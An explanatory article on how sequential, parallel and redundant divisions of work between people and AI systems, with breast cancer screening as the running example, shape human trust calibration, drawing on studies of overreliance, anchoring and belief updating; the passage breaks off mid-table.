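# Dividing Work Between People and AI in Sequence, in Parallel or Redundantly, and How It Affects Trust Calibration

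## What are sequential, parallel and redundant arrangements, and what does calibrated trust mean?

A person and an AI system can share a job in three basic ways. In a sequential arrangement, one works on a case first and the other then works on the same case, usually with access to the first result. In a parallel split, they handle different cases or different parts of the job. In a redundant arrangement, both assess the same case without seeing each other's results, and someone then compares the two. The arrangement affects how well the person can judge when to rely on the AI, which researchers discuss as trust calibration.

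Breast cancer screening shows the differences well because researchers have tried all three arrangements there. Staff known as readers examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decide whether to send her back to routine screening or recall her for further tests.

### Double reading without AI

In many European countries two people read every mammogram. In England this is mandatory, according to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance on image reading (2024). Each service chooses whether to use a setting in the national software that hides the first reader's opinion from the second, which makes the second reading "blind". Even with the setting on, supporting paperwork can reveal the first opinion. The guidance cites evidence that blind reading finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Double reading can therefore be a redundant arrangement in one hospital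 and a sequential one in another.

If one reader wants to recall the woman and the other does not, the case normally goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. A guideline document from the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer (ECIBC) distinguishes this from consensus, where the two original readers discuss the case until they agree. Some English services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to bring down a high recall rate. According to the NHS guidance, an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot add to the cancers the readers have found, because a cancer they both missed will not normally reach arbitration. An arbitrator can, however, dismiss a cancer that one reader found by siding with the other.

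A table of counts makes the usual measures of reading easier to follow. Suppose one reader reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. The counts are invented, but the recall rate is close to the 4.76% (38,295 of 805,206 women) that Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* reports for first readers at 33 UK centres.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
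|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,500 | 9,520 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears: 9,500 of 9,900, or about 96%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, 80 of 480, or about 17%. The recall rate is 480 of 10,000, or 4.8%. (Machine-learning papers use "recall" as another word for sensitivity. In screening it means calling a woman back.)

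Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the disease is this rare. The reader in the table classifies 95.8% of the women correctly. A rule that cleared everybody would classify 99% of them correctly but find no cancer.

### The same task with an AI system

In a sequential arrangement, the AI often goes first. It marks suspicious areas on the images, and the reader sees these marks on opening the case. The reader can also go first, recording an opinion, called a provisional judgment, which they may revise after seeing the AI's output. In both orders, the reader sees the AI's output before making the final decision.

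In a parallel arrangement, the AI and people decide different cases. In breast screening, for example, the AI might score all the mammograms, clear the lowest-scoring ones by itself and leave only the rest to human readers. If the readers also see the AI's scores for their cases, their part of the work is sequential as well.

In a redundant arrangement, the AI replaces one of two readers who work without seeing each other's answers. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* compared using the AI as the first reader with using it as the second. In both versions, disagreements between the AI and the human reader went to arbitration. The human reader commits to an answer before learning the AI's, and may learn it only if the two disagree.

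Labels vary between fields. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis, uses the names "concurrent overlay" (both radiologists see the AI's marks as they read), "triage" and "independent second reader" for nearly the same three types. "Parallel" is the most confusing label, because in computing it usually means dividing the work, but in diagnostic medicine parallel testing means giving two tests to the same patient, which is a redundant arrangement.

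Experiments on AI advice use "sequential" in a narrower sense. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and called a procedure "sequential" if participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. In a "concurrent" procedure, participants see the advice from the start. Both are sequential arrangements in the broader sense, because a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's finished output.

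Real systems also mix the types. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two human readers and, where needed, a third decided each case without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again and could see the regions the AI had marked as suspicious. This arrangement is redundant until the human and AI decisions are compared, and sequential after that. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated another mixture, in which the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. When they disagree, a second human reads the case. In a stricter variant, the AI counts as the second reader only when both agree *not* to recall, so a second human also reads every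 case that the first reader wants to recall.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the most influential definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, which may be a machine, to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is what she then does, such as accepting the AI's answer or handing it a case.

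Trust makes people more likely to rely on automation, but other factors also matter. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that the benefit is not worth the effort. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A reader with a long queue of mammograms, for example, might go along with an AI simply to get through them.

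A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure reliance, and one about reliance may not either. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, participants reported how willing they would be to rely on the system in later tasks, which is an intention rather than behavior. Team accuracy is also a separate measure, because someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is more accurate than she is will improve her results without judging any of them.

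Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the main failures. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

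Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm without considering how rare its target is. In the mammogram table, a reader with a specificity of about 96% still recalls five women without cancer for every woman who has it, and an AI with the same figures would do the same. A person who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore every alarm. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate work without due regard for the effect on human performance. The term is relevant here because managers choose the arrangement, and the individual reader seldom does.

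### The four outcomes of advice

Relying well on AI is easier to illustrate with cases that have two equally common answers than with rare diseases. Suppose a person working alone is right on 85% of such cases and the AI on 90%, and that each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Over 1,000 cases, the person would make 150 errors and the AI 100. Accuracy is a fair measure here because always giving the same answer would be right only half the time.

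In each case, the AI is right or wrong, and the person either follows its answer or does not. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call following the AI adherence and not following it overriding. Suppose the person knows the AI is 90% accurate and, out of 1,000 cases, accepts its answer in 900 picked at random and gives the opposite answer in the other 100.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
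|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 cases) | Correct adherence: 810 | Detrimental override (underreliance): 90 |
| AI wrong (100 cases) | Detrimental adherence (overreliance): 90 | Corrective override: 10 |

She gets 820 cases right, or 82%, which is worse than either she or the AI would do alone. This assumes she gives the opposite of the AI's answer on the remaining 100 cases. If she instead works those out herself, at her usual 85% accuracy, she gets 895 right, still five fewer than the AI alone.

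The table doesn't show whether the AI's advice affected the person's answer. If an AI clears a woman who has cancer and the reader clears her too, this counts as following wrong advice, but the reader might have ignored the AI and missed the cancer unaided. The only way to find out is to have the reader record a judgment before seeing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts more strictly, using only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. If the AI is right, the person either switches ("correct AI reliance") or keeps their answer ("incorrect self-reliance"). If the AI is wrong, keeping the answer is "correct self-reliance" and switching is "over-reliance". This kind of counting requires a first answer, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had participants answer before they saw the advice.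 A workplace that shows the AI's output from the start therefore has no direct record of whether people rely on it too much.

### Calibration on average and case by case

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) defines calibration as the accuracy of the trust judgment and notes that "warranted trust" and "appropriate trust" mean much the same thing.

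Trust can be accurate on average without being accurate case by case. The person in the example correctly believes that the AI is right 90% of the time, and she relies on it 90% of the time, so her calibration is perfect on average. But she accepts 90% of its right answers (810 of 900) and 90% of its wrong ones (90 of 100), so she is no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "temporal specificity" for how closely it follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. A reader whose trust has high resolution would trust an AI more on the kinds of image it handles well and less on the others.

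The gap between the two kinds of calibration can be very large. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this for an AI that is right on 66.7% of two-option cases. A person who follows the AI on exactly 66.7% of cases can get anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of all cases right, depending on which ones they follow it on. With a 90% accurate AI and 90% reliance, the range is 80% to 100%.

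Some common tests for overreliance would miss the problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three signs of overreliance: a person accepts advice more often than the AI is right, accepts wrong advice more often than right advice, or gives up her own correct answers for wrong advice more readily than she gives up wrong answers for right advice. Someone who accepts 90% of all advice at random shows none of these signs.

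Showing people more information can also make their trust less calibrated from case to case. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

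Even good calibration may not help much. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes a warning from Chiou and Lee that calibrated trust alone does not ensure better performance, and that it does not matter when the person and the automation perform well and badly on the same cases. A reader who knows that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of image gains little by taking over if she is just as unreliable on it. Accuracy rates of 85% for the person working alone and 90% for the AI don't show how many errors they share. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors. If the person makes all of the same errors, the two disagree on 50 cases and the AI is right on all 50. If she makes none of them, they disagree on 250 cases and she is right on 100.

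## What does each arrangement let a person learn about the AI's reliability?

A person starts working with an AI system with some expectation of how often it will be right, and she revises that expectation as she watches the AI succeed and fail. How well she can do this depends on what she sees, which differs greatly among the three arrangements.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, calculate trust from two running totals. Each success adds a fixed amount to a success total, and each failure adds a fixed amount to a failure total. Trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. The totals don't start at zero, because people have expectations before they see any results.

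Suppose a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, and the person starts with a success total of 3 and a failure total of 1. Her trust is then 75%. The AI gets nine of the next ten cases right and fails on case 4. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Case | AI's answer | Success total | Failure total | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | Right | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | Right | 5 | 1 | 83% |
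| 3 | Right | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 4 | Wrong | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | Right | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | Right | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 7 | Right | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 8 | Right | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| 9 | Right | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| 10 | Right | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The failure lowers trust in the AI by 19 points, and the next six successes raise it by only 13. It would take twelve successes after the failure for trust to return to 86%.

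Some of this drop would have happened even without the extra weight on failures. If a failure added 1, as a success does, the failure on case 4 would still have cut her trust from 86% to 75%. Another success would have raised it only to about 88%, because someone who already expects the AI to succeed learns little from one more success.

The extra weight matters more in the long run. With equal weights, trust approaches the AI's true success rate. With unequal weights it settles at

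trust = (r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of cases the AI gets right, and s and f are the amounts that a success and a failure add. For a 90% accurate AI with the weights in the table, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment where 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' own threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The fitted weights varied between participants, but failures generally weighed more than successes. Given a participant's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, which Guo and Yang adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139.

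The model didn't fit every participant. Four reported almost no trust throughout, and some others' trust rose and fell without settling. Also, a trust rating of 0.82 doesn't mean the person believes the AI is right 82% of the time (participants rated the drones' reliability separately). A rating that settles below the true success rate therefore doesn't prove that the person underestimates the AI.

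### What the person gets to see

In the model, people learn right after each case whether the AI succeeded, but at work they often don't. In breast screening, further tests show fairly soon whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a cancer in a woman the readers cleared may not come to light for years. Sometimes people never learn the right answer. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. A person who doesn't learn the right answer can only check the AI's answers against her own.

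When the AI goes first in a sequential arrangement, a person sees its answer on every case but forms her own opinion with that answer in view. Suppose she would disagree with the AI on 22% of cases if she worked alone, but seeing its answer first leads her to agree in half of them. She then disagrees on only 11%, so the AI seems more reliable to her even though its accuracy is the same. She can avoid this by recording a provisional judgment before she sees the AI's answer.

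In a parallel split, the person doesn't see most of the AI's work. If the AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms by itself, the human reader never sees those images and can't notice a cancer the AI missed. The cases she sees are a selected sample and may give a misleading picture of the rest. To learn how well the AI does on the cases it handles alone, she needs audits, statistics or a colleague's account.

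Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, studied how a colleague's rating of a drone changes a person's trust in it. They had 15 pairs of participants search for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each participant worked with one drone, rated it and shared the rating with their partner, who then updated their own trust in that drone without having just used it. In the study's model, a partner's rating changes a person's trust more if it is far from their own rating and if they trust the partner. When the model included partners' ratings, its errors were 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 without them. The comparison somewhat favors the fuller model, because it has more adjustable parameters and Guo and colleagues tested both versions on the same ratings they had fitted them to. Still, it is plausible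 that people who split the work learn partly from each other, though a colleague's rating can also pass on the colleague's mistakes.

A person who chooses which cases to hand over can get stuck with a wrong estimate of the AI's reliability. Okamura and Yamada (2020) point out in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* that people recalibrate only in response to new evidence, and they may get none until they change what they do. Suppose a person is right on 85% of cases, knows it, and expects the AI to be right on 75%. She does every case herself, so she never sees the AI's work. After a thousand cases she still expects 75%, even if the AI would have been right on 90%.

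A redundant arrangement avoids both problems. The AI answers every case, whatever the person thinks of it, and she commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's. The two can therefore be compared on every case, without the AI's answer having influenced hers. But someone still has to show her the comparison. If she hears about the AI's answer only when it differs from hers, she has to keep count of the other cases to know how often they agree.

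Arbitrating disagreements can show a person how her accuracy compares with the AI's. Suppose she is right on 85% of cases and the AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 13.5% of cases, and only she is right on 8.5%. If the arbitrators always decided correctly, she could subtract the second figure from the first and learn that the AI is five percentage points more accurate than she is, without anybody checking the cases on which they agreed. She still wouldn't know how often the AI is right, because the arbitrators never see the cases that she and the AI both got wrong.

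### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

If people are never told the correct answers, they tend to judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. When each case has only two possible answers, it is easy to calculate how far this will mislead them.

The 85% accurate person and the 90% accurate AI are both right on 76.5% of cases (0.85 × 0.90) and both wrong on 1.5% (0.15 × 0.10), so they agree on 78%. If the person assumes her own answers are correct, she will conclude that the AI is right 78% of the time, which is 12 points too low. A person who is right on only 60% of cases agrees with the same AI on 58% (54% plus 4%) and, by the same reasoning, underrates it by 32 points. Less accurate people, who have more to gain from the AI's help, are therefore more likely to think it is bad.

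The weaker judge is also less able to tell a good AI from a bad one. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the person who is 85% accurate would see agreement drop from 78% to 57%. The person who is 60% accurate would see it drop only from 58% to 52%, a change she could easily mistake for chance. A person who guesses agrees with any AI half the time, so she can't learn anything about its accuracy from how often they agree.

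She could correct for her own errors if she knew how common they were. With independent errors the formula is

AI's accuracy = (agreement − own error rate) / (1 − 2 × own error rate)

For the person who is 60% accurate, this gives (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.20, or 90%, which is the AI's actual accuracy. But if she believes she is right on 85% of cases, she gets (0.58 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 61%. Lu and Yin recommend helping people understand their own accuracy, for instance by having them decide past cases and telling them how they did.

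Shared errors raise a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy. By the disagreement counts given earlier, the AI looks 75% accurate to the 85% accurate person if they share no errors, and 95% accurate if she makes all of its errors. An AI that makes the same errors as she does will therefore look more accurate to her than one that gets those cases right.

Agreement is an even worse guide when the condition is rare. The reader in the earlier screening example recalled 480 of 10,000 women. An AI that cleared everyone would agree with her on the other 9,520, or 95%, but would find no cancer.

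Lu and Yin tested whether people use agreement in this way. Psychologists had already found that people judge human advisers partly by agreement, especially on questions where they feel sure of their own answer. Lu and Yin recruited 301 people online to predict whether one person at a speed-dating event wanted to see another again, based on both people's profiles. Participants gave their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. For the first 20 tasks, Lu and Yin chose ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, though the majority had been wrong on six of them.

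The AI agreed with the pilot majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these 20 tasks, depending on the group, but its accuracy was 70% in every group. Lu and Yin kept the accuracy constant by pairing each task where the AI disagreed with a correct majority with one where it disagreed with a wrong majority. Participants didn't learn how accurate the AI was. They all then did the same ten harder tasks and saw the same AI predictions.

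In those ten tasks, the group that had seen the most agreement relied on the AI more than the group that had seen the least. Their final answers matched the AI's more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, and when they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often, by about half a standard deviation. People who had seen more agreement also thought the AI was more accurate. The trend was similar whether the AI was right or wrong, so seeing more agreement increased overreliance as well as appropriate reliance.

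In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 tasks that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% relied on the AI more, and past agreement no longer had a clear effect. An accuracy figure can also be misleading if later tasks differ from the ones it was based on.

A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Participants who mostly felt sure when they agreed with it relied on it less if they also felt sure when they disagreed. For those who mostly felt unsure when they agreed, confident disagreements made no significant difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who are unsure of their own judgment may miss a useful warning sign. This result is weaker than the others because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the AI. To even them out, Lu and Yin analyzed only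 308 of the 402 participants, which partly undoes the random assignment.

All three experiments used laypeople and a speed-dating task. The arithmetic also applies to a radiologist, although she has better reasons than they do to trust her own answers.

### How people update when they see the truth

People may not fully use good evidence even if they get it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants did grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. The same simulated assistant helped with all three, but it was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel ones and 90% of the picture ones. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had not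 used it, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a version of the counting model that gives successes and failures equal weight. To measure how firmly participants held their starting beliefs, the researchers asked them what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. A person who starts at 75% and expects to move to 80% after a success or 60% after a failure is acting as if she had already seen three successes and one failure. The model then uses those counts to calculate how far her estimate should move after each later result.

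On average, participants adjusted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. After a first failure, the person in the example would drop from 75% to about 67%, although her own stated expectations imply 60%.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found a pattern that the average doesn't show: 67.3% of the changes between one estimate and the next were exactly zero. The estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as they should have under the model. People were also more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. So people seem to mostly keep their belief and occasionally revise it almost fully. But some participants may have left the slider unchanged because they rounded their estimate or didn't bother to move it by two points, and the reanalysis can't separate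 these cases from beliefs that stayed the same.

A person can respond too little to the AI's results overall and still respond more to its failures than to its successes.

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For each 10-point difference in their beliefs at the end of one task, their starting beliefs on the next differed by 3 to 4 points. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think people should start each task afresh. That seems too strict, because an assistant's performance on one task can be some guide to its performance on another, and participants could not know that the experimenters had set the accuracy for each task separately. Still, carrying beliefs over is a practical risk with a multipurpose assistant, because good answers about pictures can lead people to expect good grammar checking.

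### Why a belief can change while reliance does not

Okamura and Yamada define trust as a person's estimate of the chance that the AI will succeed. They assume that she relies on the AI when this estimate is higher than her estimate of her own chance. Under this assumption, a change in trust affects what she does only if it changes which estimate is higher.

In the ten-case run above, trust moved between 67% and 86%. A person who expects to be right on 60% of cases would rely on the AI throughout, even after it fails on case 4. A person who expects to be right on 85% would hand over only case 4, the one the AI gets wrong, assuming she sees the AI's results even on cases she does herself. With failures counting double, her trust settles at about 82% in the long run, so she keeps rejecting an AI that is right on 90% of cases. If successes and failures counted equally, her trust would settle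 at 90% and she would rely on the AI.

Showing people how reliable an AI is doesn't always change whether they rely on it. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, 116 participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes and chose at each checkpoint between the drone's automatic inspection and their own. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and an indicator on the screen always showed its current reliability. Participants who saw only the indicator kept using the automatic inspection even when they would have done better inspecting the road themselves. Warnings that appeared only when a participant was relying too much on the automatic inspection did change people's choices. The choices alone don't show whether participants who saw only the indicator missed the drop in reliability or noticed it and carried on.

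The separate effect of self-confidence is less clear. Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of whether they let it answer. When the researchers controlled for those beliefs, self-confidence still reduced reliance according to their abstract, but did not predict it according to their introduction.

Many researchers use reliance as a stand-in for trust. For example, *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) treats following an opinion as trusting it, on the grounds that there is no definitive way to measure trust itself. This approach can miss changes in trust that don't alter whether a person relies on the AI, and a change in self-confidence can look like a change in trust.

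In Lu and Yin's second experiment, among participants who learned that the AI had been right on 80% of the tasks, those who had agreed with it more often rated it as more competent and reliable. But they did not rely on it more, and if anything they relied on it slightly less. Lu and Yin suggest that participants also learned something about themselves from the accuracy figure. If their errors were independent of the AI's, a person who agreed with it on half the tasks would have to conclude that she was only guessing, while one who agreed with it on 80% could conclude that she was always right. The person who was guessing has a strong reason to follow the AI even if she rates it lower.

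## When one judges after the other, does it matter who goes first?

In a sequential arrangement, the first answer can influence the second. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis before thinking about a case may look mainly for evidence that fits it. If she writes down her own diagnosis first, she can compare the AI's answer with it, which could keep her from accepting a wrong one, but she may also be reluctant to change her mind when her own diagnosis is wrong.

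### Anchoring and commitment

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives and adjusting too little afterwards. Some public agencies use AI in a way that may encourage it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes systems where an official first sees the AI's assessment and then presses one button to confirm it or another to change it, without stating a judgment of their own. One example is RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that anchoring occurs, because the officials may mostly be agreeing with correct predictions of low risk. To test for anchoring, researchers have to vary whether the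 person or the AI judges first.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of order in online shopping by asking 278 people to judge four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, that they might buy for a friend. Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and then the other. They rated the product after each step. The AI summary changed opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. So asking people whether an AI's answer swayed them may not reveal anchoring.

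There is less direct evidence that people cling to their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch (an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no association). This held after controlling for whether the AI and the participant were right. But the data came from only 27 people, all of whom answered first, so the analysis can't show whether committing to an answer made them less likely to switch.

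Keeping one's own answer is sometimes the right choice. The person in the earlier examples is right on 85% of two-option cases and the AI on 90%, with independent errors, so they disagree on 22% of cases. She would be right on 85% of all cases if she always kept her answer, 90% if she always switched to the AI's, and 98.5% if she could always tell which of them was right. Judging first helps her if it makes her better at telling which answer is right, but harms her if it only makes her switch less often.

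### Experiments with radiologists and mock jurors

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their findings.

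The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output first and on 89% when they judged first. Most findings were absent from most X-rays, so both groups would have agreed with the AI often in any case. The effect is clearer close to the 60% threshold, where a small change in the AI's score decides whether a flag appears:

| AI's confidence score | AI-first group marked finding present | Judge-first group marked finding present |
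|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold (55–59%) | 20% | 25% |
| Just above the threshold (60–65%) | 48% | 40% |

The AI-first group responded much more strongly to the flag. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups marked it present about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists look more carefully for conditions that could kill the animal.

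Seeing the AI first helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the judge-first group. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the judge-first group, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm. (Marking every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time.)

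The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. This looks like too few. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on 11%. Each finding is either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the four-point gap in accuracy means that it was the AI about two-thirds of the time. The share is also about two-thirds for the AI-first group, so radiologists rejected a lot of good advice in both orders. Some of their errors may be defensible, though, because the answers counted as correct came from a majority vote among radiologists who often disagreed.

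The order may have affected attitudes more than accuracy. Radiologists in the AI-first group called the AI useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% in the judge-first group, though with so few participants this could be chance. The AI-first group also wanted a colleague's opinion more often when they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged (11% against 6%). Recording a provisional judgment took no extra time overall, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who judged first often spent little of that time on the AI's output.

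*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect of wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image, they saw a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
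|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms wrong. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided readings, so some of the drop may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. The experiment also had no group that judged before seeing the suggestions, so it can't show whether a provisional judgment would have protected them.

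*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many errors such advice would cause in routine screening. This susceptibility is not specific to AI. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

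Agudo and colleagues compared the two orders, using laypeople and invented criminal cases. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI gave an assessment that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when participants saw them before judging, even though the assessments were no longer on the screen when they gave their judgment.

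### Doctors diagnosing written cases

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested both orders in *From Tool to Teammate*, with 70 US physicians and a customized GPT-4. The physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group gave each case to the AI at the start and could use its analysis to form their answers. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as Google or PubMed, and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI replied with its own analysis and compared it with their answers, and the physicians decided whether to revise.

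Two physicians graded each case without knowing which group it came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The average score was 85% for the AI-first group and 82% for the judge-first group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about an 8-point advantage for seeing the AI first to about a 2-point advantage for judging first.

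Without AI, the average was 75%. There was no separate control group, so this figure comes from the judge-first group's initial answers. Part of that group's improvement to 82% could in principle come from looking at the case a second time.

The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16) on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. This is weaker evidence than a difference in the total score would have been, because it was one of several secondary outcomes. The groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

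The physicians who judged first were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their score for actionable decisions rose in 52 of nearly 150 cases and fell in 12. This may be because the physicians received a written comparison with reasons and had to decide whether to keep or change their answers, while the radiologists saw scores and flags for 33 findings at once and could simply move on. How firmly people stick to their first judgment may therefore depend partly on how the AI presents a disagreement, but no experiment here tested that.

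The AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Everett and colleagues give its score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. They also give a median of 89.5% in the discussion, so the 90% may be the median and the 87% an average. Neither figure differs significantly from the scores of the physicians who used the AI.

### Trainee teachers and misleading advice

Unlike Everett and colleagues' study of physicians, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) included deliberately bad advice. In it, 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one situation, a student rarely spoke in class but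 took notes and finished the assigned work. The misleading advice was that the student was not engaged and that the teacher should call on students at random.

One group answered, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. A second group saw the advice from the start, and a third had no AI. Each participant with AI received good advice on six situations and misleading advice on the other six, without being told which was which. Yan analyzed 218 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly.

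| | AI first | Judging first |
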